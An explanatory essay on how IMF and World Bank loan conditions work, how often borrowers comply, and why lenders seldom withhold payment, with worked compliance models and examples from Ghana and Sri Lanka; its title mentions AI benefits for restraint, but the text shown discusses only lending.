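# Whether aid buys policy change: the record of IMF and World Bank loan conditions, and what it predicts for AI benefits offered in return for restraint

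## How loans with policy conditions work

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are lenders owned by their member governments, and nearly every state belongs to both. A conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, set them up in 1944. The IMF lends to governments with a balance of payments problem, meaning the country is running short of the foreign currency it needs to buy imports and make payments on its foreign debts. Its money comes mainly from members' subscriptions, called quotas, and it expects repayment within a few years. The World Bank lends for development over much longer periods, and it gives the poorest countries very easy terms. Most of its loans pay for projects such as roads or power lines, but a substantial share goes into the borrowing government's general budget to support policy reform.

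Both institutions practise conditionality, which means that a government receives money on the condition that it takes stated policy actions. In its current description of the practice, the IMF gives examples that include limiting government borrowing from the central bank, reforming state-owned companies and strengthening anti-corruption rules. It pays out most of its financing in instalments, or tranches, and checks the borrower's performance before releasing the next one.

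### How the IMF's conditions grew

The IMF's founding charter contained no explicit rule about policy conditions, and members disagreed about whether loans should carry them. *Conditionality and design of IMF-supported programmes*, a 2019 paper by a group of European central bankers (the IRC Task Force on IMF and Global Financial Governance Issues), traces the dispute. Britain and almost every other member wanted the right to draw money automatically. The United States, the only likely creditor at the time, wanted protection against misuse. In 1952 the IMF decided that a member could draw the first slice, equal to the quarter of its quota it had paid in gold, more or less as of right. For anything larger, the member needed a stand-by arrangement, which let the IMF judge the government's economic programme before lending. By 1955 the principle was that the larger a drawing was relative to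 quota, the stronger the justification it needed.

The IMF's first formal guidelines on loan conditions date from 1968. Britain had just received an exceptional stand-by arrangement with no quantitative performance clauses, and the argument over equal treatment that followed led the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member states, to write rules. The Board revised them in 1979 to stress flexibility, after developing countries complained that the conditions ignored their social and political circumstances. Conditions expanded in the 1980s, when the IMF began to ask for "structural" reforms such as privatisation and trade liberalisation, which are much harder to reverse than a budget cut. The 1979 guidelines were vague about how many binding conditions a programme could have, so the number rose, and staff used reviews and up-front requirements to reach policy areas outside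 the IMF's traditional core of monetary and fiscal policy.

The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, for which many critics blamed the IMF, led the Fund to scale back its conditions. Its *Guidelines on Conditionality*, adopted in 2002 and still in force, tell staff to apply conditions sparingly, to matters that the government can control and that are generally critical to the programme's goals or to monitoring it. In 2009 the Board abolished binding structural conditions, under which a missed privatisation deadline could by itself block a payment. Comparisons between older and newer figures need to account for this change. The most recent review of the whole system ended on 14 September 2026, and according to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, the directors again called for programmes without excessive conditions.

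### One programme from request to last tranche

Ghana's latest IMF loan is an example of how loans with policy conditions work. By 2022 the country's public debt and inflation were rising fast and its currency was unstable. In July of that year, its government asked the IMF for help.

Much of the bargaining over a loan request takes place inside the IMF. *Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) describes how the department responsible for the region drafts a blueprint, specialist departments amend it, and management clears it before a staff team meets the government. If the two sides agree, the result is a "staff-level agreement", which still needs the Board's approval. The government sets out its intentions in a letter of intent, usually with a longer policy memorandum attached.

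The IMF denies that these papers are a contract, though they look like one. Its guidelines state that an arrangement is not an international agreement and tell staff to avoid contractual language. A government that abandons its programme therefore breaks no treaty. The IMF economist Mohsin Khan (2001) observed in *IMF Conditionality and Country Ownership of Programs* that the IMF also has no court to turn to if a borrower defaults. The immediate sanction is to withhold money not yet paid.

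Ghana reached a staff-level agreement with the IMF in December 2022. Before the Board would vote, the government had to complete several prior actions, which are steps a borrower must take before the IMF approves a loan or completes a review. These included new taxes, which parliament passed at the end of March 2023. Ghana had also stopped paying most of its foreign debt, so the IMF wanted assurances from other governments that they would restructure its debts to them. On 17 May 2023 the Board approved a loan of 2.242 billion SDR, the IMF's unit of account, according to the IMF (2025). The loan was worth about $3 billion, to be paid out over three years, with roughly $600 million available immediately.

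Each later tranche depended on a review. The IMF normally holds one every six months, and it judges the borrower against conditions of different strength:

- **Performance criteria** are binding. They are numerical targets for things like the budget deficit or the central bank's reserves, and the borrower must meet them on a fixed test date, or continuously. A miss blocks the next tranche unless the Board grants a waiver.
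- **Indicative targets** are also numerical, but a miss does not block payment. The IMF uses them where the economic outlook is too uncertain for a binding number, and often converts them into performance criteria later.
- **Structural benchmarks** are reforms, such as a new tax administration system, that staff often cannot reduce to a number. They need no waiver either. The Board weighs them when it decides whether the programme as a whole is on track.

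The fifth review went as most reviews are meant to. IMF staff visited Accra from 29 September to 10 October 2025, and on 17 December the Board released about $385 million. The IMF (2025) called Ghana's performance "broadly satisfactory" but acknowledged delays to some complex structural reforms. The structural conditions were not binding, so the Board could weigh the delays alongside other considerations and still pay.

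At the sixth and last review, Ghana had missed a binding condition, a performance criterion that capped the Bank of Ghana's claims on the central government and public entities at the end of December 2025. Xinhua's *IMF board approves final 371-mln-USD disbursement for Ghana after economic reform review* (2026) attributes the breach to cost-sharing under a programme of domestic gold purchases. The breach was small and temporary, and the government had taken corrective action. The IMF's rules permit a waiver on those grounds if the Board still expects the programme to succeed. In July 2026 the Board granted one and paid the final $371 million.

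A refusal would have left the review incomplete and interrupted the programme. An interrupted programme may resume if the government gets back on track, perhaps after negotiating a new timetable, or it may never resume. The borrower can't draw the remaining money during the interruption. The IMF can also require prior actions at the review stage. Sri Lanka's government and IMF staff agreed on a combined fifth and sixth review on 9 April 2026, but Daily FT's *IMF says Board to consider SL review within weeks* (2026) reported that Sri Lanka had to complete several prior actions before the Board's decision. The Board completed the review on 27 May and made $695 million available, according to the IMF (2026).

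### The World Bank: from promises to completed actions

The World Bank began attaching policy conditions to its loans later than the IMF. Its charter directs it to lend for specific projects except in special circumstances, and for its first three decades it mostly did. In 1980, when oil prices were high and many borrowers were in trouble, it began to make adjustment loans, which support a programme of policy reform. Turkey and Kenya were among the first borrowers.

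The classic adjustment loan worked much like an IMF programme. The government received one tranche when the loan took effect and another, perhaps a year later, once it had carried out further reforms. The Bank also tried "floating" tranches, which a government could collect whenever it finished the reform in question. Khan recommended this arrangement to the IMF because a rigid timetable strains governments and narrows their choices.

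Today the Bank calls this lending development policy financing and usually designs it differently. The government first completes an agreed list of prior actions, such as passing laws or signing decrees. The Bank's board then approves the operation, and the Bank pays the whole sum at once. Because the reforms come before the money, the Bank seldom has to decide whether to withhold a second tranche from a government that has met only some of its conditions. Often the operation is one of a series of two or three, and the Bank indicates in advance which reforms it will expect before the next one.

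A government that is paid only after it passes a law can still repeal the law once it has the money, or fail to apply it. It can also offer as a prior action something that it was about to do anyway. *The Modalities of Conditionality* (2002), an IMF staff study, found no significant link between the number of prior actions and a programme's later success after allowing for the country's past record. This counts against treating a prior action as proof of commitment, though the evidence applies only loosely to the World Bank because it comes from IMF loans, which combine prior actions with later conditions.

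### Inducement, commitment and safeguard

It is tempting to describe all of this as buying reform. That is only one of the reasons for attaching a condition.

In inducement, the lender pays a government to do something it does not want to do. A president who cuts a fuel subsidy may lose the next election, and the loan is meant to make the cut worthwhile anyway. This is buying policy change in the strict sense, and it is what most critics and many defenders of conditionality have in mind.

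Commitment is different because the government already wants the reform but may not stick to it, or may not be believed. A finance minister who wants a small deficit in January may know that the cabinet will want to spend by October. Signing an IMF programme attaches a penalty to that spending in advance. It can also reassure private investors, and it gives the government somebody else to blame for unpopular measures. The IRC Task Force calls conditionality a "contract-like" commitment mechanism for this reason, though it finds mixed evidence that private money follows an IMF programme. The IMF's *Ghana 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) includes the country's request for a Policy Coordination Instrument, a three-year programme with targets and reviews but no loan. A government that saw conditions only as something to accept in exchange for IMF money would have no reason to request one.

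Safeguard conditions protect the lender. A bank can demand collateral, but as Khan pointed out, countries that come to the IMF generally have none that foreigners would accept; if they had, they could borrow privately. The Rothschilds secured their 1818 loan to Prussia on the royal estates, and after the Ottoman default of 1875 the bondholders obtained a council that controlled the empire's revenues. A ceiling on new foreign borrowing is a milder way to improve the odds of repayment. The IMF also charges borrowers the same basic rates whatever their risk, so it cannot make up for the risk by charging some of them more. A safeguard can protect the lender without changing policy, if the government would have been prudent anyway.

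The same condition can serve more than one of these purposes, and outsiders often cannot tell which is the main one. The IMF's official guidelines discourage inducement. Under them, the IMF should approve a loan only if the government is "sufficiently committed" to carrying out the programme, which in principle excludes a government that would act only for the money. In practice, the IMF has lent to many governments that clearly did not meet this standard.

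### When does a government comply?

Political scientists and economists often treat compliance as a calculation: Reinsberg and colleagues summarise the standard view as a government complying for as long as the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost. A slightly more explicit version makes it easier to see where a bargain fails. The government complies when

q × B ≥ C

Here B is how much more the benefit is worth to the government than its best alternative. C is what the government loses by complying, minus anything it gains from the reform itself. q is how much breaking the condition raises the chance of losing the benefit. It is defined as an increase because loans sometimes stop for unrelated reasons. If a government that complies has a 5% chance of losing the money and one that does not has a 25% chance, q is 0.2.

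Suppose B is 100 and C is 30. At q = 0.2, the government expects to lose 20 by breaking the condition, less than the 30 it would lose by complying, so it breaks the condition. At q = 0.4, the expected loss from breaking it is 40, so the government complies. Only the credibility of the threat differs between the two cases. The government complies when q is above C divided by B, which is 0.3 here.

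B is easy to overestimate. If another lender would step in with money worth 60 to the government, B falls from 100 to 40, and q must be at least 0.75 for compliance to be worthwhile. B also shrinks as a programme goes on, because money already paid is no longer at stake. By June 2024, after the second of six reviews, Ghana had received about $1.6 billion of its $3 billion, according to the IMF (2024). At the last review the IMF could withhold only $371 million, though the true stake was probably larger because other creditors were watching too. A single tranche also has to support every condition attached to it. If the government would lose 15 from each of ten reforms, it would lose 150 in total, which is more than a benefit of 100 can offset even if the lender is certain to enforce.

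The test also explains why signing a loan agreement is poor evidence that a government intends to reform. Signing brings in the first tranche, and the difficult reforms may not fall due for a year. Khan warned that governments can be so eager for the first payment that they accept conditions they do not believe in. If they also expect a waiver later, q is low and they risk little by signing. A prior action must be completed before the money is paid, so q is close to 1 for that step, but this does not raise q for later steps.

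Compliance alone does not show that the benefit bought anything. If C is zero or negative, the government would carry out the reform without a loan, whatever the values of q and B. So a benefit can have bought policy change only where C is above zero. Commitment complicates this slightly, because C may be negative when the minister signs and positive by the time the cabinet wants to spend. The threat of losing a tranche can then change what the government does, but the government asked for that threat because it wanted the reform, so it would be odd to say that the lender bought the policy.

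Additionality is the part of a policy change that would not have happened without the loan or other benefit. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on what the same government would have done without the loan. It can also be partial. If a government would have cut a subsidy in 2028 and a loan persuades it to do so in 2026, the lender should credit the loan only with bringing the cut forward by two years.

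## How often borrowers meet the conditions

Governments that borrow from the IMF meet most of the conditions in their programmes, yet close to half of the programmes go off track. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Montiel, Cohen-Setton and Li 2024), a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, compares 38 unusually large loan programmes from 2002–23 with 73 of normal size. Borrowers met 90% of the binding numerical targets in the large programmes and 88% in the others, and carried out 72% to 75% of the structural reforms on time. But 45% of the large programmes and 47% of the normal ones went off track.

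The compliance figures look so good because they cover only the reviews that the IMF completed. If a government misses so many targets that a review never takes place, those misses don't enter the average. As a result, the compliance rate is a poor guide to whether a programme survived. When Montiel and colleagues sorted the large loans into four groups by type of crisis, the share that went off track ranged from 29% to 64%, while the share of numerical targets met stayed between 87% and 94%.

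### One programme, several scores

Suppose an IMF programme has six reviews, with ten binding conditions at each. It pays seven equal tranches, one at approval and one after each review. The government meets nine of the ten conditions at each of the first three reviews, and each time the Board waives the tenth. At the fourth review it meets only five, so the IMF does not complete the review, and the programme lapses.

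Several accurate measures of the government's compliance give different results. The government met 27 of 30 conditions (90%) in the completed reviews, 32 of 40 (80%) if the fourth review is included, and 32 of the 60 (53%) in the original plan. It completed half of its reviews and collected four of seven tranches, or 57% of the money. A researcher who sorts programmes only into finished and unfinished will record this one as a failure.

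Another problem with the share of conditions met is that it treats all conditions as equal. The IMF's *Review of the 2002 Conditionality Guidelines* (2005) does this openly, on the grounds that any system of weights would create worse problems. But a government could publish nine audit reports, refuse to sell the loss-making electricity company, and score 90%. The share also rises if the lender sets easier conditions. Prior actions score close to 100% almost by definition, so a compliance rate for the World Bank's current policy loans, which rely on them, would mean little.

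Waivers are better documented, because the Board must decide on each one. Counting them gives a minimum for the number of binding conditions that borrowers missed. But the IMF grants a waiver only when it wants the programme to continue, so a programme that collapses at its first review may have no waivers, just like one in which the government did everything it promised. A waiver may also cover a reform that was merely late or incomplete. The IMF's *Ecuador* (2026), the staff report for that country's fifth review, includes requests for waivers of missed performance criteria, but also reports faster growth than expected and record international reserves.

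Completed reviews show whether a programme continued, and they capture failures that the other two measures miss. But they reflect the IMF's behaviour as well as the borrower's, because the IMF decides whether performance was good enough. The share of programmes counted as interrupted also depends heavily on how long a delay has to be to count. Among 26 IMF programmes approved in 2001–03 that had expired by the end of 2004, 73% had an interruption of more than three months, 62% had one of more than six months, and 35% had one of more than a year.

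Some early studies judged compliance by how much of a loan the government drew. If it drew less than about three-quarters, researchers inferred that it had failed to meet the conditions. But a country whose economy recovers early may stop drawing because it no longer needs the money. Reinsberg and colleagues rejected the measure as too noisy for this reason.

Finally, evaluators can rate the result. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) covered programmes running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. It counted a programme as successful if the country did not need to borrow again under a follow-up programme and its vulnerability to crisis had fallen or stayed low. When Montiel and colleagues applied this test to their own sample, about a third of programmes passed, but they had the necessary ratings for only about half of the cases and warned readers against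 relying on the result. World Bank evaluators also rate adjustment loans after they close, and in a sample studied by David Dollar and Jakob Svensson, roughly a third had failed. Such ratings are useful for judging the lending but are a poor guide to compliance, because a government can do all it promised and then suffer a drought, or ignore the programme and still recover because the price of copper rises.

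### The record since the 1970s

The political scientist Stephan Haggard made one of the first counts of compliance in a 1985 article on the IMF's Extended Fund Facility, which provides longer loans than a stand-by arrangement and usually requires deeper reforms. Of 30 programmes, 24 were renegotiated, had payments interrupted or quietly lapsed. The IMF formally cancelled 16 of these 24, nearly all because the borrower had not complied. This is the highest failure rate in the literature, and it probably exaggerates the general problem because the sample is small, the programmes were ambitious, and many of them ran into the debt crisis of the early 1980s.

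*Aid and Power* (1991), by Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye, is the standard early source on the World Bank. They reviewed the conditions of adjustment loans to nine countries in the 1980s and judged that governments had carried out a little over half. That is far below the 88–90% for the IMF's numerical targets, but the comparison is unfair to the Bank because its conditions were mostly structural reforms, which are harder to carry out than a ceiling on central bank credit.

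The largest count is by Reinsberg and colleagues, who compiled the review dates of 668 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2009. They treated a stand-by arrangement as interrupted if a review was more than 90 days late, and allowed 180 days for longer-term programmes. They did not count a missed review if a replacement programme began within the same period. By this definition, 371 programmes (56%) were interrupted. Of all 668 programmes, 241 (36%) stopped permanently and 189 (28%) stopped temporarily. Both figures include 59 programmes that resumed once and later stopped for good.

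Of the programmes, 297 ran without a serious delay, and another 130 stopped but later resumed and completed their reviews. So nearly two-thirds of all programmes reached the end, including about a third of those that had stopped.

The 56% interruption rate overstates how often governments deliberately broke their promises. Reinsberg and colleagues describe these interruptions as due to compliance problems, but they acknowledge that administrative delays and changes of political leadership can also hold up a review. The count also depends on coding decisions. In a 2018 draft of the same study, Reinsberg and colleagues counted 414 interruptions among the same 668 programmes. The rate also understates how many programmes had a binding condition go unmet, because a programme can run to the end without interruption if the Board waives every condition the government missed.

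According to the IMF's 2005 review, 42% of the programmes approved in 1995–97 stopped permanently. The share rose to 56% for 1998–2000 and fell to 27% for 2001–03, after the IMF had begun to limit its structural conditions in 2000. The comparison is rough because only 26 of the 60 programmes from the last period had expired when staff did the count. Non-concessional loans were overrepresented among those 26, which included only seven of the 33 programmes for the poorest countries. Three of those seven had stopped permanently. Temporary interruptions of more than six months remained about as common as before, and only about a quarter of the expired programmes from 2001–03 completed all their reviews broadly on time.

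IMF staff also worried that fewer programmes might be failing because the IMF was forgiving more, rather than because governments were doing more of what they promised. Staff had expected waivers for structural performance criteria to become less common under the new guidelines, because the remaining conditions were supposed to be the critical ones, but the waiver rate did not fall. Reinsberg and colleagues report in a 2018 draft that the share of binding structural conditions the IMF waived rose from about 5% in the mid-1980s to about 30% in the mid-2000s. For conditions on economic stabilisation, such as budget and credit targets, the share was mostly below 5% throughout.

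This makes it unlikely that permanent interruptions fell only because borrowers behaved better. It does not prove that the IMF became more lenient, since structural conditions may have become harder to meet. Nobody can extend the series to the present, because binding structural conditions ended in 2009.

| Source | Period | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggard | Mid-1970s to early 1980s | 30 extended IMF programmes | Renegotiated, interrupted or lapsed | 24 of 30 (80%) |
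| Mosley, Harrigan and Toye | 1980s | World Bank adjustment loans to nine countries | Conditions carried out | A little over half |
| Reinsberg and colleagues | 1980–2009 | 668 IMF programmes | Interrupted at some point | 56% |
| Reinsberg and colleagues | 1980–2009 | 668 IMF programmes | Never resumed | 36% |
| Reinsberg and colleagues, 2018 draft | Mid-1980s to mid-2000s | Binding structural conditions in IMF programmes | Waived | Rose from about 5% to about 30% |
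| IMF, 2005 review | Approved 1995–97 | 79 expired programmes | Never resumed / any interruption over six months | 42% / 54% |
| IMF, 2005 review | Approved 1998–2000 | 63 expired programmes | Same | 56% / 76% |
| IMF, 2005 review | Approved 2001–03 | 26 expired programmes | Same | 27% / 62% |
| Montiel and colleagues | 2002–23 | 111 IMF programmes | Went off track | 45–47% |
| Montiel and colleagues | 2002–23 | Completed reviews of those programmes | Binding numerical targets met | 88–90% |
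| Montiel and colleagues | 2002–23 | Completed reviews of those programmes | Structural conditions met on time | 72–75% |

Over four decades and under several definitions of failure, roughly a quarter to a little over half of IMF programmes have ended early or gone off track without finishing. Haggard's 80% is higher partly because it includes programmes that the two sides renegotiated. The definitions differ from row to row, so the last column doesn't establish a trend.

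The IMF's 2026 review of its lending covers 2018 to 2024. *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a staff presentation given while the work was under way, put the number of programmes at 132. According to Channel Africa, the review found that countries which acted promptly and kept going rebuilt their financial buffers. In others, "repeated shocks and implementation failures" prevented a return to medium-term external viability, the ability to make their foreign payments without exceptional help. The period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and a sharp tightening of credit, so shocks must account for some of the trouble.

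One reform in the 2026 review should improve the evidence. The IMF will regularly compare results with a programme's original targets and assess each programme more systematically when it ends. At present, the IMF and the borrower can revise targets during a programme. Ecuador's fifth review, for example, included a request to modify performance criteria as well as requests for waivers. A government may have good reasons for asking, but after several revisions it can meet its latest targets and still finish far from the original ones.

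### Why longer lists fail more often

Reinsberg and colleagues think many programmes fail because the IMF asks for too much. To test this, they counted the binding conditions in each programme's first year and checked whether the programme later stopped for good. They left out conditions added in later years, since the IMF might have added them in response to existing problems.

Their basic model estimates how the probability of permanent interruption changes with the number of conditions. It controls for the size and length of the loan, the share of conditions waived and whether the country is poor. Other versions add the state of the economy and later shocks to it, domestic politics, the borrower's importance to powerful IMF members, or its past record with the Fund. In all five versions, programmes with more conditions were more likely to be permanently interrupted. An increase of one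 standard deviation in the number of conditions, a fairly typical difference between programmes, raised that likelihood by at least 2.4%.

The effect is small, and the paper does not treat it as causal. The IMF might impose more conditions on governments it distrusts, many of which would have failed even with a shorter list. It might also impose fewer conditions on governments it expects to struggle, which would hide some of the damage done by long lists. The analysis lacks a good measure of political will, which affects both the terms a government receives and its efforts to carry them out.

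To get around this, Reinsberg and colleagues used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects failure only by changing the number of conditions. They multiplied the number of countries under IMF programmes in a given year by the average number of conditions the borrower receives across all its programmes. They reasoned that a busy year at the IMF affects the terms for countries that usually receive many conditions differently from the terms for countries that usually receive few. With this method, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions raised the likelihood of failure by at least 11.5%.

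The larger figure depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly. Years when many countries borrow tend to be crisis years. If the countries that usually get long lists are also those hit hardest by a global crisis, the method will attribute some of the crisis's damage to the conditions. The paper calls a problem of this kind highly unlikely. It also reports similar results from two other instruments and from comparisons of programmes within the same country, which remove the effect of permanently weak institutions. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but its size does not.

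Long lists of conditions probably do make failure more likely, though how much more is uncertain. Suppose a government has a 95% chance of meeting each binding condition, independently of the others. It then has about a 60% chance of meeting all of ten conditions (0.95¹⁰) and about a 21% chance of meeting all of thirty (0.95³⁰). The true chances are higher because failures cluster. A single recession, for example, can break the targets for tax revenue, the deficit and reserves together. Still, the calculation helps explain how high compliance and frequent trouble can coexist. In 1999, according to the 2018 draft by Reinsberg and colleagues, the average country under an IMF programme faced 26.3 conditions and implemented 24.2 of them, or 92%. One binding condition among the two or so it missed could be enough to hold up a loan instalment.

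The kind of condition matters as well. Programmes that required price liberalisation or institutional reform were more likely to fail permanently, while those that required measures to raise revenue tended to have fewer temporary interruptions. The total number of conditions still had an effect after accounting for these differences.

Reinsberg and colleagues look to bargaining between the IMF's departments to explain why it writes programmes that borrowers can't carry out. The regional department, which drafts the programme, knows the country and will have to deal with its government for years. The specialist departments work across many countries, and each has policies it cares about. The most powerful of them, now called Strategy, Policy and Review, usually pushes for more conditions. A regional team could take the dispute to senior management, but doing so harms the staff's reputation,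 so they tend to give way. Each department gets its condition, and none of them suffers much if the whole list proves too long. A former head of an IMF country team told the researchers that staff lose little standing when a programme fails.

Governments eager for the first payment accept these lists, often expecting waivers later. In the best-known case, a loan to Indonesia during the Asian financial crisis came with 117 conditions. The IMF's official historian later said that "obviously, nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises". Timothy Geithner, who ran the predecessor of the IMF's Strategy, Policy and Review department before he became US Treasury secretary, suggested that the Fund had been both too tough and too accommodating, setting unrealistic aims and then tolerating the inevitable failure to reach them.

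The evidence for the departmental explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Every IMF programme goes through the same internal process, so there are no programmes without it for comparison. Reinsberg and colleagues looked at situations where the IMF's leadership was likely to pay closer attention. They found that long lists predicted failure only when the G7 countries, the Fund's main shareholders, were relatively divided in their foreign policy preferences, and only for loans that took longer than usual to approve. They infer that close attention from the leadership restrains the departments. But, as they point out, powerful members might also help a favoured borrower later by supporting waivers, which would weaken the link between long lists and failure even if the departments had behaved as usual.

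Indonesia also fits this theory poorly. Its loan was among the most closely watched in the IMF's history, so inattentive leadership can hardly explain the 117 conditions. If everybody knew that the list was impossible, the IMF was knowingly exaggerating its demands. The researchers' interviewees rejected that as a general explanation of how programmes come about, partly because an interruption harms the borrower, but it may still explain some large programmes.

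### Unwilling, unable or unlucky

A government may miss a condition because it does not want to comply, because it lacks the officials or the votes in parliament, because a shock has changed the situation, or because the terms were unrealistic from the start. The reason matters because the test q × B ≥ C describes a choice. A larger benefit or a more credible threat might persuade an unwilling government to comply, but neither will enable a government whose tax office has no working records to meet a December revenue target.

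Mauro Mecagni's 1999 study, which Reinsberg and colleagues summarise, comes closest to a direct count of why programmes were interrupted. Mecagni examined 36 programmes between 1986 and 1994 under the Enhanced Structural Adjustment Facility, through which the IMF then lent to poor countries, and found 51 interruptions. In 33 of them, the government had strayed from the policies it had agreed to. In ten, the government had broken down, which made it impossible to continue. The other eight came from disagreements with the IMF over future reforms.

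The eight disagreements, only 16% of the total, are the clearest cases of unwillingness, because the two sides could not agree on what the government should do next. In the ten breakdowns, about 20%, the government was clearly unable to comply. It had ceased to function, so even a larger loan could not have changed the outcome.

Most of the uncertainty is about the other 33 cases. Mecagni traced this "policy slippage" to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters, so it was not always the government's choice. A drought that destroys the harvest would count, as would a cabinet's refusal to cut its own spending. He did not find that programme design or poor monitoring was responsible, which seems to contradict Reinsberg and colleagues.

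The studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Mecagni asked what went wrong in programmes that had stopped, and the answer is usually the last thing that happened. A programme with thirty conditions may fail after a drought that a programme with ten would have survived. Someone studying that case would blame the drought, even though a statistical comparison of many programmes would pick up the effect of the number of conditions. Mecagni's study also comes from inside the IMF, where staff might find it easier to blame events in the borrowing country than their own drafting, although the larger study does not show that he misclassified any case.

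The statistical results also support a role for bad luck. Reinsberg and colleagues found more permanent interruptions where foreign reserves were low or falling and where the current account, roughly the balance of a country's trade and income with the rest of the world, was getting worse. Their index of state capacity had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against incapacity as a cause, because one index for a whole state is a poor measure of whether a particular ministry can run a particular reform. The limits can be very specific. In 1994, for example, the IMF wanted the Philippines to change oil pricing and taxation as prior actions for completing reviews. Both changes needed congressional approval, and some IMF staff thought this was more than the political system could handle at once.

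Domestic politics had no significant effect in the main models either, though earlier studies had linked interruptions to approaching elections and to the number of political actors able to block a reform. The IMF's own decisions may partly explain the difference, because it often gives democratic governments fewer conditions when it expects opposition at home. If it does this well, politically weak governments will get easier loan terms and won't fail much more often than others.

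The evidence suggests that the headline failure rates overstate how often governments took the money and then chose not to reform. At least a fifth of the interruptions in Mecagni's study did not result from a government weighing costs and benefits, and shocks or unrealistic terms must explain some of the slippages. The number is unknown, partly because governments can easily disguise unwillingness. A government that never meant to sell its state airline can blame a fall in the markets, and if it also promised a hundred other things, it can claim with some justification that it had too much to do.

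## Why lenders seldom withhold the money

A lender that sees through such excuses still has to decide whether to stop paying. In the test q × B ≥ C, even a very large benefit has no effect if the government expects to receive it whether or not it complies. The IMF interrupts more than half of its programmes, though it often resumes them or lends to the same government again later. Berlinschi (2014) observes that the World Bank, by contrast, almost never cancels a programme, even when the borrower has obviously not complied. In their survey, Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list the weak threat of sanctions and the competition among donors as two of the four main constraints on conditional aid.

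### The Samaritan's dilemma

In 1975 the economist James Buchanan coined the term "Samaritan's dilemma" for the problem that people who expect help have less reason to avoid needing it. The dilemma arises in conditional lending because a lender who cares about a country's people does not want to punish them for what their government did. A game with two moves shows why the lender's threat to withhold the money is then not credible.

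The government first decides whether to carry out the reform. The lender sees the result, then pays or withholds the loan. As before, the government values the loan at 100 and the reform at −30. The lender values the reform itself at 40. It values the loan's help to the population at 60 with the reform and 40 without it, because money does more good under better policies. If the lender withholds the money, it can put it to another use worth 10.

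| Government | Lender | Government's gain | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms | Pays | 70 | 100 |
| Reforms | Withholds | −30 | 50 |
| Does not reform | Pays | 100 | 40 |
| Does not reform | Withholds | 0 | 10 |

If the government breaks the condition, the lender gains 40 by paying and only 10 by withholding, so it pays. The government can foresee this. It gains 100 by doing nothing and 70 by reforming, so it does nothing, and the lender gets 40. If the lender could bind itself beforehand to refuse, the government would get 70 by reforming and nothing otherwise, so it would reform, and the lender would get 100. Without that ability, q is zero, because the lender pays whether or not the government reforms.

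In Svensson's formal model in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, donors give aid partly according to the needs of the poor. Recipient governments foresee this, so they have little incentive to make the poor better off. Svensson reports preliminary statistical support for the model. Economists would say that the aid contract is not time-consistent, meaning that the donor has good reason to abandon its terms when the time comes to apply them.

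One solution is to let a tougher agent decide. An agent who values help to the population a fifth as much as the lender does puts it at 8 without the reform and 12 with it. This agent refuses to pay after a breach, because 8 is less than 10, but still pays after a reform, because 40 plus 12 is more than 50. An agent who valued the help only a tenth as much as the lender does, at 4 and 6, would keep the money even after a reform, and a government that foresaw this wouldn't reform. So in this example the lender needs an agent who is tougher than itself, but not by too much. Hagen (2003) shows in *Samaritan Agents* that in some cases a donor does better with an agent who cares more about poverty than the donor does.

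The threat to withhold money can also be empty when both sides are self-interested. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* uses a game in which donor and recipient each try to get as much as they can from the aid and its conditions. It predicts that governments will generally break conditions without penalty, unless somebody compensates the people who lose from the reform or the policies are shown to work in practice. The African record fits this prediction, except in Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana. Because compensation affects C, it can help even when nobody believes the lender's threats.

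Real lenders play the two-move game many times, so refusing one government may influence others. In the example, the lender gives up 30 by refusing (it gets 10 instead of 40), but it would gain 60 if the refusal persuaded a single other borrower to reform. A lender with a hundred borrowers should therefore benefit from being tough. But the way aid agencies are run gives the people who decide on today's tranche little reason to care about a reputation that will mostly benefit their successors.

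### Budgets that must be spent

*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (Svensson, 2003) provides the most direct evidence on whether payment depended on reform. For some 200 structural adjustment programmes, it compares whether the government reformed with the share of the committed money that the lender paid out while the government should have been reforming. The two were uncorrelated, and on average governments that kept their promises collected no larger a share than governments that broke them. Taken literally, this means that q was about zero, in which case no loan could have been large enough to buy a reform.

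That reading is a little too strong. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) calls the evidence preliminary. The share of the money paid during one period is a rough measure that leaves out other penalties, such as a smaller loan next time. The lack of a correlation also doesn't show why the lender paid. Some of the governments that failed to reform had presumably suffered droughts or price collapses, and a sensible lender would have forgiven them. Forgiving them would weaken the correlation, but if the lender had regularly punished deliberate breaches, some trace should still have shown up in 200 programmes.

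The programmes also date from when the World Bank still paid in tranches. The Bank now pays only after the borrower has completed agreed prior actions, so the question is whether it would refuse the next loan.

Svensson attributes lenders' failure to withhold money to the way donors budget. Most donors decide centrally, often in parliament, how much each country will get, and local managers pay the money out later. By the time a manager learns that the government has broken its word, there is typically no other use for the money. In the game, the value of the alternative falls from 10 towards zero, which makes paying even more attractive.

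He supports this with a study of the Swedish aid agency Sida by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues. Many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40% of their annual budget in the last two months of the budget cycle, and it was not uncommon for division chiefs to come up with their own projects at the end of the year to spend more. Only 2% of the staff who answered said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. A former chief economist of Sida added that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent money and may cut the next year's allocation in response. By the time anybody evaluates a project, most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs.

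Voters unintentionally make this worse. A Swedish taxpayer can see what share of the budget goes to aid but not whether a school in Tanzania has textbooks, so politicians who want to show that they care about poverty talk about the amount. Suppliers and consultants follow aid closely because their income depends on it. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (2004) models a recipient government that exploits this. It awards an aid-funded contract to a company from the donor country, which then lobbies the donor to keep paying because it would lose the contract if the aid stopped.

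But publicity can also give officials a personal reason to withhold money, if they expect scrutiny for continuing to pay. Around 2004, researchers tracking a Tanzanian education programme found that only about 20% of the money for school books, one of the programme's largest parts, was reaching schools. When the Norwegian news reported this, Norway's Auditor General began to investigate whether the embassy should have kept paying.

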